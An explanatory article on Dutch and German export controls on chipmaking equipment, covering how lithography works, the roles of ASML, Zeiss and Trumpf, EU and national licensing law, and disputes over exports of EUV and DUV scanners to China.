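# Dutch and German export controls on chipmaking equipment

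## How advanced chips are made and what Dutch and German firms supply

Dutch and German export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain chipmaking machines, parts, software and know-how outside the European Union. In practice, they mainly concern China. The two countries matter because no factory can make the most advanced chips without products from a few of their firms. ASML, in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, builds the machines that print the finest circuit patterns, using optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. The United States has pressed both governments to restrict more of this trade, with partial success.

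### The production cycle

A chip begins as a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. A chip factory, or fab, builds the circuit on the wafer in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*.

In the first step, deposition, a machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material over the wafer. The fab coats this film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and moves the wafer into a lithography scanner, which uses light to project a circuit pattern onto it one section at a time. The pattern is on a plate called a mask, and the scanner's optics shrink its image before it reaches the wafer. Li (2023) explains in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* that light makes the exposed areas of the more common kind of resist easier to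 dissolve. The fab washes those areas away, and the remaining resist works as a stencil. In the next step, etching, reactive gases, or for some jobs liquid chemicals, remove the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. For some layers, the fab also fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. It then strips the leftover resist and cleans the wafer, because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip.

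During inspection, measuring tools check whether the printed lines have the right width and position, and software uses the readings to correct later exposures. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, says that its scanners could not produce the ever-smaller features of advanced chips without this control software. The whole process takes months (ASML's publications variously give more than three, up to four and up to six). A fab cannot finish the cycle without a good enough tool for every step, so governments that want to hold back advanced chipmaking control other tools as well as scanners.

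### Why lithography sets the finest feature

Deposition tools can lay down films a few atoms thick. The width of a line on the chip, however, depends first of all on the image that the scanner projects, and light blurs when it passes through fine patterns. The Rayleigh criterion states the limit:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature that the scanner can print. In a tight pattern of parallel lines, where the gaps are as wide as the lines, it is the width of one line. λ (lambda) is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, such as the resist, the mask design and the angle of illumination. Engineers have lowered k₁ over decades, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for a single exposure. To shrink features much further,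 a toolmaker has to shorten the wavelength or enlarge the aperture.

The industry has done both. ASML's *Light and lasers* traces the move from mercury lamps, which emit blue and ultraviolet light at 436 and then 365 nm, to lasers that emit deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at 248 and then 193 nm. A dry DUV scanner has air between the last lens and the wafer. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the material in that gap multiplied by the sine of half the angle of the cone of light. Air has an index of about 1, so a dry scanner's aperture cannot exceed 1. An immersion DUV scanner fills the gap with a thin layer of water, which has an index of about 1.44 at 193 nm, and this raises the aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. ASML developed the technique in 2003. It shrinks the finest feature by more than a quarter while still using 193 nm light.

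Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was a much bigger jump. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, more than fourteen times shorter than in immersion machines. Most materials, including lenses, absorb this light, so the designers had to replace every lens with a mirror and put the whole light path in a vacuum. Each mirror has over 100 thin layers to reflect as much light as possible. The numerical apertures are smaller than in immersion machines, at 0.33 in the standard model and 0.55 in the newest one, which ASML calls High NA, but the shorter wavelength still lets EUV machines print much finer features.

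| Scanner type | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest feature in one exposure if k₁ = 0.25 | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 248 or 193 nm | below 1 | above 48 nm (at 193 nm) | Layers with larger features; simpler chips |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | up to 1.35 | 36 nm | Fine layers, and finer ones through multiple patterning |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | The most critical layers of the most advanced chips |
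| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6 nm | Development work; ASML expects volume production from 2027 |

The values in the fourth column are calculated from the formula, and real processes stay somewhat above them. ASML quotes 38 nm for immersion. Chip generation names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm" are labels that do not correspond to any of these numbers, and the lines on such chips are a good deal wider than the names suggest.

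Newer types of scanner have not replaced older ones, because a fab picks the scanner that suits each layer. ASML says DUV machines produce most of the layers in microchips, with EUV kept for the most intricate. A fab with a full set of EUV scanners therefore still needs immersion and dry machines. It matters more for export policy that a fab with immersion scanners and no EUV can still print features some way below 38 nm.

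### Multiple patterning and overlay

It does so by multiple patterning, which means printing one layer in several exposures or process steps. Suppose an immersion scanner can print lines that repeat every 76 nm (a 38 nm line and a 38 nm gap) and the chip needs lines that repeat every 38 nm. The fab can divide the pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh resist, then prints and etches the missing lines in the gaps.

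The other solution doubles the number of lines with only one exposure. The scanner prints the lines at the wide spacing, and a deposition tool covers their sides with a thin film. Etching then removes the original lines but leaves the film, so each line is replaced by two narrow ones. Repeating the process gives four. The film's thickness sets the spacing, and much of the work shifts from the scanner to the deposition and etching tools. The fab still needs the scanner again to cut the long parallel lines into the shapes the circuit requires.

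*Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moores Law* explains that printing with 193 nm light takes several masks and many passes because the wavelength is much longer than the features being printed. Every pass takes up machine time and can introduce defects, which lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. EUV can often print the same layer in one exposure. ASML has an interest in saying so because it sells the machines, but the number of steps supports the claim. A fab without EUV can therefore still make some advanced chips, but more slowly and at greater expense.

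How far a fab can push the method depends heavily on overlay, which is how accurately a new pattern lands on an earlier one. In the example with two masks, the finished lines are 19 nm wide with 19 nm gaps. If the second exposure lands 4 nm to one side, one gap narrows to 15 nm and its neighbour widens to 23 nm. An error that would do little harm on a coarse layer can cause a short circuit or misplace a connection here. Engineers rate a scanner by its dedicated chuck overlay (DCO), the error in nanometres when one scanner aligns a new pattern on an earlier one with the wafer on the same chuck, the table that holds it. The error is usually larger when different scanners print the two patterns. Dutch and American rules also use DCO to sort immersion scanners into more and less sensitive ones.

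### Who makes the machines

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners for chip production. The encyclopedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had developed a prototype of its own, but a prototype needs further development before it can run day and night in a fab. ASML's main competitors in DUV are Nikon and Canon of Japan.

ASML reports only 327 lithography systems for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* lists 48 EUV and 131 immersion systems shipped that year, which leaves roughly 150 dry ones. The 48 EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion, an average of about €240 million each, and Silicon Canals puts the price of a High-NA machine at about €350 million. A licensing office in The Hague thus deals with shipments that are large, expensive and easy to trace, and a single refusal can matter.

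ASM International, based in Almere, is another leading Dutch toolmaker. It makes deposition equipment and is best known for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Its name resembles ASML's because it and the electronics group Philips set up ASML in 1984 as ASM Lithography. ASM International and ASML are now separate companies.

ASML says it buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies. Carl Zeiss SMT, the semiconductor arm of the Zeiss group, based in the south German town of Oberkochen, is its sole supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optical components for its scanners, under an exclusive arrangement. In the risk factors it discloses to investors, ASML warns that if Zeiss stopped deliveries for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

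Zeiss also depends on ASML. ZEISS's *Extremely precise, extremely successful* (2025) describes its EUV optics as unique to ASML, which leaves Zeiss no other customer for them. In 2016, ASML agreed to pay €1 billion for 24.9% of Zeiss SMT, mainly to speed up the next generation of EUV machines (*ASML Gains Minority Stake in Zeiss for EUV Development*, 2016). The High-NA scanner came out of that work. Its projection optics alone have more than 40,000 parts and weigh around twelve tons, according to Wiley Industry News' *High-NA-EUV for global microchip production*. *A Chip War Made in Germany?* (Germann, Rolf and colleagues, 2024) uses Bloomberg data to put Zeiss's share of ASML's costs at over 25%, the largest of any supplier it could identify.

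Trumpf, a family-owned maker of machine tools and lasers near Stuttgart, supplies the laser used to generate EUV light. No lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nm, so the EUV source produces it by firing laser pulses at droplets of molten tin. A generator shoots out the droplets, each about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second. A weak pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into plasma, a hot electrically charged gas that gives off EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Trumpf says its newest laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. Zeiss mirrors then collect the light and carry it to the mask and on to the wafer. Other German firms sell tools and materials directly to fabs, but Germany's importance in advanced lithography comes mainly from these lasers and mirrors.

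American and Japanese companies make most of the other leading equipment. Among the American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA is strong in inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron is strong in deposition, etching, cleaning and resist coating.

### Why governments restrict the trade

Smaller features let designers put more transistors on a chip and get more computing out of each watt. Training and running artificial intelligence takes very large numbers of these chips, both processors and the fast memory that feeds them data. ASML reports that makers of the most complex chips have to use the latest EUV systems. When the United States introduced broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China in October 2022, it cited their use in advanced military systems, including nuclear weapons research. Many weapons in service run on much older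 chips, so the military argument for controlling the newest tools is largely about computing power for simulating weapons, sifting intelligence and steering autonomous systems. The tools are also easier to control than the chips, because few firms in few countries make them, while chips are small and pass through many hands.

The allies agree on the most advanced equipment, and neither the Dutch nor the German government is asking to sell EUV scanners to China. They disagree on older immersion scanners, which can make ordinary chips and, with multiple patterning, some advanced ones. They also disagree on servicing, which covers maintenance, repair, spare parts, software updates and technical support for machines already installed. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the American grievance. KLA, Lam Research and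 Applied Materials may not service tools in China's advanced fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would press the allies to close that gap. Servicing matters because scanners last a long time, and about 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use.

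## Who decides on an export licence: EU, Dutch and German law

Each EU government decides whether a company on its territory may export a chipmaking machine, but largely under common rules. The main law is Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Suppose, for example, that a Chinese chipmaker orders an immersion DUV scanner from ASML.

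### Does the machine need a licence?

ASML starts with the EU dual-use list, Annex I of the Regulation. A company needs a licence to export any item on this list from the EU. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. Scanners come under electronics. The entries define machines by technical performance, not model name, so ASML has to compare the scanner's resolution and overlay with the thresholds.

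If the scanner is not on the EU list, ASML checks the Dutch national control list. Under Article 9 of the Regulation, a member state may control further items for reasons of human rights or public security, including the prevention of terrorism. It must notify the European Commission and the other member states. The Dutch list includes immersion scanners with somewhat worse overlay than those on the EU list.

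A machine on neither list can still need a licence under Article 4, known as the catch-all, if the authorities tell the exporter that it is or may be intended for certain uses. These are chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and their missiles, a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and use in illegally exported military goods, according to *The New EU Dual-Use Regulation Enters into Force*, a guide by the law firm Hughes Hubbard. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. Sixteen have done so, Belgium only in part, but the Netherlands and Germany have not, according to the European Commission's *Information Note* (2026).

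The catch-all is hard to apply to a commercial fab. Military end use broadly means building the item into military goods or using it to make or maintain them. A fab that makes processors for phones and data centres does not obviously do that, even if an army later buys some of the chips. The EU's arms embargo on China also comes from a 1989 political declaration, so lawyers can argue about whether it triggers the rule. These arguments don't arise for machines on the control lists, because the exporter needs a licence whatever the customer plans to do with them.

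Article 8 applies similar tests to technical assistance, which includes repairs, maintenance, training and advice. A company needs a licence to help a customer with a listed item if the authorities inform it that the item may serve one of the catch-all uses. If the company itself knows of such a use, it must notify the authorities. Hughes Hubbard adds that the rule covers some assistance given inside the EU. An engineer's visit therefore does not need a licence under this article just because the machine is listed. Different rules apply to the spare parts, software and technical documents used in servicing, because they can be listed items themselves.

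### From application to decision in the Netherlands

ASML may find the scanner on the Dutch national list. Article 9 gives the member state the power to make such a list, and Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree (*Besluit strategische goederen*) passes that power to the minister responsible for foreign trade. The minister uses it by issuing a ministerial regulation, which does not need a vote in parliament. The regulation for chipmaking tools, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, and took effect on 1 September 2023.

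ASML files its application with Dutch Customs. The application has to name the buyer, the end user and the final destination. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement of how the customer will use the machine.

In the Netherlands, the minister decides on export licences and carries the political responsibility, because Article 2 of the ministerial regulation requires a licence from the minister. Customs handles the paperwork, although Mayer Brown's English summary, *The Netherlands Publishes New Export Control Rules for Production Equipment for Semiconductors* (2023), describes it as the authority that grants the licence. The EU Regulation requires governments to weigh their international obligations, sanctions, foreign and security policy, the end use, and the risk that the item ends up with someone else.

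The minister can attach conditions to a licence, mainly to ensure that the machine reaches the stated user and is used only for the stated purpose. The minister can also withdraw a licence if the exporter gave false information or broke a condition, or for reasons of Dutch foreign and security policy. The government can use the last ground to stop a shipment it has already approved.

When the rule began, the ministry expected 24 applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, few enough for officials to look closely at each one.

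A licence can cover more than one sale. The explanatory notes to a second Dutch list, the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), distinguish individual licences from global ones, which can cover many shipments by the same exporter. A company needs an internal compliance programme to get a global licence. Any exporter that meets the conditions can also use a general licence, which is a standing permission to export to certain destinations.

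### A licence requirement is not a ban

Exports under this system need a licence, and the government decides on each application individually. The Dutch rule forbids companies to export the listed equipment without a licence, which can be misread as a ban. The minister could have banned the exports outright under Article 9 but chose a licence requirement instead. According to the explanatory notes of 2023, this is because the government wants to check beforehand who will use the equipment and for what, since chips made with it can contribute to advanced weapons.

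National control lists apply to all destinations outside the EU's customs territory unless an entry specifies otherwise (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*), and the Dutch rule does not name China. For items on the EU's common list, a general licence called EU001 covers eligible exports to the United States, Japan, Britain and a few other close partners. It does not cover Taiwan or South Korea, home to TSMC and Samsung, two of the largest buyers of ASML's machines. ASML needs Dutch permission to export there too, and the Dutch government grants it.

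EU sanctions ban companies from selling or exporting anything on the EU dual-use list to Russia, with limited exceptions. A company that wants to sell a listed scanner to a Chinese customer must instead apply for a licence.

A minister who refuses every export licence application for a given product and country gets the same result as a ban, but can change course without changing the law. Outsiders also cannot learn the policy from the published rule. How strict the Dutch controls are therefore depends on how ministers use them as well as what is on the list.

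### What happens to German parts

Zeiss's optics and Trumpf's lasers generally cross the Dutch-German border to ASML without an export licence. The explanatory notes of 2023 define export as taking goods out of the EU's customs territory and expressly exclude moving them within it. The EU does require licences to move a small group of very sensitive items within its territory. These items, listed in Annex IV of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, are in fields such as stealth technology and cryptanalysis, not lithography.

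Once ASML has built the parts into a scanner, they leave the EU under ASML's Dutch licence, and the German government does not decide separately on the finished machine. The Dutch government is therefore the main decision-maker on scanners, which helps to explain why American pressure has concentrated on it.

German law applies when a German company exports something itself, for example if Zeiss sends a replacement optical module straight to China. The company applies for a licence to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), an agency under the economics ministry. BAFA checks the module against the EU list and Germany's own additions, which are in the Export List attached to the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance (*Außenwirtschaftsverordnung*). Germany added some chip and quantum items to the Export List in 2024.

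| | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Common controls | EU dual-use list | EU dual-use list |
| Legal home of national additions | Ministerial regulation under the Strategic Goods Decree | Export List of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance |
| Where the exporter applies | Customs | BAFA |
| Who decides | Minister responsible for foreign trade | BAFA, which consults ministries on sensitive cases |
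| Who checks the shipment | Customs | Customs |

The Dutch and German governments can reach different decisions on the same kind of item. The Regulation makes it harder for exporters to exploit such differences. If one member state has recently refused a licence, another must consult it before approving essentially the same transaction. The second state may still approve the licence, but it must explain its decision to the other member states.

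The two countries also differ on brokering, where a dealer arranges a sale between countries outside the EU. According to the European Commission, the Netherlands requires a licence for brokering unlisted items that may serve one of the catch-all uses. Germany has not extended its brokering rules in this way.

### What a neighbour can do with the Dutch list

Suppose a fab in Germany sells a used ASML scanner to a Chinese buyer, and the scanner is on the Dutch national list but not on the EU or German list. The Dutch rule covers only exports from the Netherlands, so the fab does not automatically need a licence.

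Article 10 lets Germany require a licence if two conditions are met. Another member state must control the item through a national list under Article 9, and Germany's own authorities must have informed the exporter that the item is or may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. Steptoe's *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force* sets out both conditions. In this example, BAFA would have to inform the fab. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* describes the same procedure for Finnish exporters.

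For this to work, authorities need to know what their neighbours control. The Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023, according to the University of Liège (2023). Lester describes a July 2026 compilation that contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland.

Article 10 is useful but a poor substitute for a common list, because it works only if officials in another member state hear about a sale in time, judge it a security risk and are willing to act. They have a fair chance of noticing the sale of a scanner, but they could more easily miss a box of specialised parts.

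### Why countries made their own lists

Most entries on the EU list come from international groups where governments agree on what to control. For chipmaking tools, the relevant group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has coordinated controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods since 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on a list and put it into effect through their own laws.

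The members change the list by consensus, so one government can block an addition. According to the National Law Review, a Commission white paper of January 2024 referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament research briefing that describes the same problem. Russia was by then fighting a war in Ukraine and under heavy Western technology sanctions, and had little reason to help the other members tighten their controls.

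Several governments responded by controlling the blocked items themselves. The Netherlands did so for chipmaking tools in 2023 and added a second list in October 2024 covering quantum computers, advanced chips, some 3D printers and further chip tools. According to the notes to that list, other EU countries had already taken similar measures and the Netherlands should follow quickly to keep competition fair. Each list bound only exporters in the country that wrote it, so a company in a member state without one could sell the same items freely unless that state's authorities used Article 10 or the catch-all.

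### The move to the common list in November 2025

The Commission wanted to put these items on the EU list, but it can amend Annex I only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted through the international groups or treaties. With Wassenaar blocked, there seemed to be no such commitment covering these items.

Russia could block additions to the Wassenaar list, so the EU relied on commitments by its member states, over which Russia had no vote. On 23 May 2025, the member states confirmed that they had committed to controlling a set of items. In its explanation of the new rules, the European Commission (2025) argued that its powers extend to commitments that governments have made as members of Wassenaar, even if the group has not yet added the items to its list.

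The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003 on this basis on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, had two months to object and did not. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025. It is "directly applicable in all Member States", according to the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), so German exporters had to follow it without a new German law. Most of the EU-only additions have numbers in a new 500 series.

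The Dutch government then had to remove from its own lists whatever the EU now controlled. It did so in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), which contains a table for converting old Dutch codes into new EU ones. It withdrew the whole list of October 2024, because every item on it had moved. Part of the 2023 list for chipmaking tools moved too. These are the main items of chipmaking equipment in the table:

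| Item | Old Dutch code | New EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners with the best overlay | 3B801.f.5 | 3B501.f.1.b |
| Tools that grow crystalline silicon and silicon-germanium layers | 3B801.a.4 | 3B501.a.4 |
| Two other kinds of deposition tool | 3B801.d.1 and 3B801.d.2 | 3B501.n.1.c and 3B501.n.5 |
| EUV pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off masks | 3B801.l | 3B501.m |
| Certain dry-etching tools | 3B901.k | 3B501.k |
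| EUV masks | 3B901.l | 3B501.l |
| Certain electron microscopes for imaging chips | 3B903 | 3B503 |
| Tools for testing wafers at very low temperatures | 3B904 | 3B504 |

Entry 3B501.f in the first row replaced the Dutch entry for precise immersion scanners, as the conversion table shows. A summary on the legal site Mondaq incorrectly labels it as EUV lithography equipment.

For Dutch companies, the move changed very little. Customs replaced their licences with EU-based ones for the remaining term and value, without asking them to apply again. The new EU list also contained two products that the Netherlands had not controlled before, but the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported them. The move had a larger effect in countries that had not controlled the items, where exporters now needed licences. The Dutch government can no longer take these items off the list by itself.

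The Netherlands kept national controls on the rest: immersion scanners with somewhat worse overlay, some deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, and certain software. For these items, it still depends on Article 10 if it wants its EU neighbours to require licences too.

The gap has since narrowed again. The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026, and the Commission used the same method for Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The National Law Review lists the new chipmaking entries, which include atomic layer deposition tools for molybdenum or ruthenium, equipment for inspecting EUV masks, and machines that clean wafers one at a time. The Dutch national list of November 2025 also has an entry for molybdenum and ruthenium tools, so the Dutch government will probably have to shorten its list again.

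### Can the Netherlands act outside Wassenaar?

*New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026), a commentary on the MATCH Act from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, claims that the Dutch and Japanese governments "cannot apply unilateral controls" on items that Wassenaar does not cover. If this were true, the Dutch minister would have no power to meet American demands for wider controls.

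The claim is wrong for the Netherlands. The 2023 Dutch regulation applied specifically to equipment outside the EU list, and its legal basis, Article 9, does not mention Wassenaar. The government has kept such controls in force since. The same commentary acknowledges that EU member states still have the authority to develop and enforce their own export controls, which is hard to reconcile with the claim.

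CSIS is more convincing when it says that the Dutch government prefers to act with other countries. A national control puts Dutch companies at a disadvantage if foreign competitors can still sell, and it exposes the Netherlands to Chinese retaliation. These are good reasons to hesitate, but they are political and economic, and a minister can override them.

The commentary also argues that joining a small group of countries to control DUV equipment would require slow and burdensome legislative work. A new treaty might require such work, but adding machines to the national list does not. The minister signed one amendment to the chipmaking rules on 2 September 2024, and it took effect on 7 September, the day after publication (Staatscourant, 2024). A further extension took about two and a half months, from signature on 13 January to entry into force on 1 April (Staatscourant, 2025).

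Article 9 allows the minister to impose a new control only on grounds of public security or human rights. The explanatory notes to both Dutch lists also defend the measures as proportionate. Wanting to please the US government or to put ASML on equal terms with its American competitors would not be enough. To control more machines, the government would need to explain what security risk those machines create, which is harder for an older scanner that mostly makes ordinary chips.

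## Extreme ultraviolet machines: the restriction all sides accept

The Dutch government has no such difficulty with EUV scanners, because they have long been on the EU dual-use list and need no national control. The American, Dutch and German governments agree that China should not get them. Chinese engineers are trying to build their own.

### From a drop of tin to a pattern

An immersion scanner starts with a laser that already emits the right light. An EUV scanner has to get its light from tin droplets, which Trumpf's laser flattens and then heats into plasma at about 200,000 °C, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The light then takes this path to the wafer:

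1. The plasma shines in all directions. A large curved mirror, the collector, gathers part of the light and focuses it through a small opening into the rest of the machine.
2. Zeiss mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. EUV light cannot pass through a glass mask, so the mask is a mirror too, and carries the circuit pattern in a material that absorbs the light.
3. A last set of Zeiss mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern and projects it onto the wafer. The mask and the wafer move in step during the exposure, and the scanner then goes on to the next field.

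Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light that reaches it. After ten mirrors and the mask, about 2% is left (0.7¹¹). A weak source therefore slows the scanner. With a tenth of the light, each exposure takes roughly ten times as long. Debris from the tin plasma also settles on the collector and dims it, so ASML feeds a little hydrogen through the source's vacuum chamber to carry the tin away.

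The machine's speed depends heavily on Trumpf's laser. Zeiss's mirrors limit how sharp the image can be, because at this wavelength a bump of a fraction of a nanometre can blur it. Each mirror takes months to make. ASML adds the rest of the light source, the stages that hold the mask and the wafer, and the control software, and it has to make everything work together.

ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but it told Reuters that it needed nearly two decades and billions of euros before the first commercial chips came out in 2019. Nikon and Canon also did early work on EUV but never brought a machine to market. A rival starting now would have to spend similar sums to win over a handful of customers who already own ASML's machines, and get its mirrors from somewhere other than Zeiss.

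### The licence that lapsed in 2019

In 2018, the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export a $150 million EUV scanner to a Chinese customer, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (January 2020). ASML did not name the customer, but Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker.

American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. Under the de minimis rule, the United States could require a licence for many high-tech products from other countries if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited the scanner and found that it fell short of the threshold, one source told Reuters, so officials had to rely on persuasion instead.

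Defence officials from the two countries met several times, and in early June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. The licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, Deputy National Security Advisor Charles Kupperman raised the matter with Dutch officials, and Rutte received an intelligence report on what could follow if China acquired the technology. The Dutch government did not grant a new licence within the eight weeks it would normally take to consider a renewal. In January 2020, ASML said it was still waiting for an answer to a new application.

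Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and the Dutch government declined to discuss the case. The licence's expiry and the lack of a renewal are better documented, because Reuters found both in the foreign ministry's public licence database. The claim that American pressure changed the government's mind is an inference, but a strong one, because the same government had approved the sale only a year or so earlier.

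The decision was made under existing law. Entry 3B001 of the EU dual-use list, which follows the Wassenaar list, already covered scanners with a light source wavelength below 193 nm. ASML needed a licence in both 2018 and 2019 but received one only in 2018. The scanner entries on the Dutch national list begin at 193 nm, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) shows, because the EU list covers shorter wavelengths. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026) overstates the restriction by claiming that the Wassenaar Arrangement prevents ASML from shipping EUV scanners to Chinese customers. Wassenaar leaves each licensing decision to the member government, so a later Dutch minister could approve such an export.

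There is no sign that the Dutch government has granted a new licence to export an EUV system to China. ASML told Reuters in December 2025 that it had never sold one to a customer there, and The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, from July 2026, describes the exports as blocked since 2019. ASML's statement does not mention the scanner that SMIC ordered, which is still in the Netherlands according to Tom's Hardware. The statement also covers sales rather than licences, and the 2018 case shows that a licence can be granted without a machine being delivered. But a new licence would reverse a policy that the Dutch government publicly defends, and neither the Reuters report nor the Economist article mentions one.

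### Parts, software and pellicles

Entry 3B001 covers listed scanners and the components and accessories "specially designed" for them. Related entries cover software for developing, producing or using the scanners, and technology for developing or producing them, including drawings and specifications. Emailing such a drawing to someone outside the EU counts as an export.

These rules bind Zeiss and Trumpf directly. Zeiss would need a licence from BAFA to send an EUV projection mirror to Shanghai, as would Trumpf to send an amplifier from the laser that fires at the tin. The entry covers components only if they are "specially designed", so it does not affect the lasers Trumpf sells for cutting sheet metal. It also does not affect the ordinary pumps, valves and sensors inside an EUV scanner, although other entries on the list may.

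The Netherlands put EUV pellicles on its first national control list in 2023, as the Staatscourant records, and the 2024 version also covers the related software and technology. Pellicles probably needed their own entry because they sit on the mask and are not part of the scanner. A pellicle is a film that keeps particles off the mask, where a single one can spoil every chip the fab then prints with it. Light passes through the film twice, on the way to the mask and back, so it must be extremely thin and still survive the heat.

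Since pellicles moved to the EU list in November 2025, a German maker has needed an export licence as well. The November 2026 update also added equipment for EUV lithography, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the customs software supplier AEB.

Most EUV scanners are outside the EU, in places such as Taiwan and South Korea, where Dutch and German officials have no say over what happens to used parts. The Economist suggests that Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains that the Netherlands joined in June 2026, could help governments unify their controls on EUV.

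### The American suspicion of June 2026

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) quotes the company's reply: "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China". ASML said the same of any component, module or equipment specially designed for use in one, which is close to the wording of the control list.

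Anonymous senior American officials told Bloomberg that they had indications of ASML exporting EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the scanners. They would not show evidence, citing its sensitivity. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof.

ASML says it knows the location of all 340 EUV scanners it has made, of which 314 are running and 26 are retired. It says the running scanners communicate with it continuously, so it would notice an interruption. A scanner weighs about 180 tonnes, has some 100,000 components and takes several aircraft to transport, and ASML says customers cannot take one apart and install it elsewhere without its help.

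These are ASML's own statements, and the company would have strong reason to deny a breach. But a stolen or diverted scanner would be missing from the production line of a chipmaker such as TSMC or Samsung, which would be hard to hide. The 26 retired scanners are harder for an outsider to account for, because a machine that is switched off sends no data.

The Dutch foreign ministry responded by describing its rules. "All equipment, components and technology that explicitly fall under these rules require a licence," it said in a statement carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. According to the Austrian magazine trend, the ministry also called its enforcement very strict. Neither statement shows whether anyone evaded the rules. On 2 July, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told The Economist that his government was not investigating the allegation at that point but would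 if there were something to investigate.

The Economist reports that some people briefed on the American case called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts consider it highly unlikely that a whole ASML scanner reached China, though some believe that components could have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. Without public evidence, there is no good reason to think that the control on complete scanners has failed, though the lack of evidence does not prove ASML right. Reuters' reporting from six months earlier gives stronger support to the concern about components.

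### The prototype in Shenzhen

The Chinese prototype that Reuters revealed in December 2025 stands in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines and finished it in early 2025. The prototype takes up nearly a whole factory floor, while an ASML scanner is about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

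The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. Two sources said the team also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates took EUV and DUV components apart and put them back together while a camera filmed each desk.

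Reuters does not report that any of the salvaged machines was an EUV scanner, so its findings are consistent with ASML's count. The prototype, or parts meant for it, could conceivably have prompted Lutnick's question, although none of the reports links them. A licence requirement does little to stop someone who collects old parts and hires retired engineers who know how to assemble them.

The team had the most trouble with the mirrors. Two sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because researchers struggled to obtain optics like those from Zeiss. A state institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, so testing could begin, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. This is some evidence that the German contribution is the hardest to copy.

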